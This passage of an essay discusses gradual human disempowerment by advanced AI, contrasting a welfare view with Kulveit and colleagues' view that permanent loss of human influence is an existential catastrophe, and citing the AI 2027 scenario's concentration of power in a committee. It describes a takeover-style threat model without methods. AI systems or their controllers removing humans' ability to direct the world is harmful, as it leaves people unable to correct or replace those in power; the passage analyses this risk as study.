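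Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe even if living standards never fall, because people could no longer direct the world's resources towards their own ends. They compare people in the worst version to cattle on an industrial farm, which get food and shelter from a system they neither understand nor influence. For a milder version, they point to the Indigenous cultures of North America. Indigenous artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but their cultures are marginal in states that other people run.

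The two views differ less when one considers whether people could regain their influence. If the committee in *AI 2027* gives control to Congress and then to the public, the concentration of power was dangerous but temporary, and the scenario ends well. If the committee keeps control, people's comfort depends on the goodwill of whoever holds power next, and they cannot replace a ruler who lacks it. So even someone who cares only about welfare should worry about losing influence.
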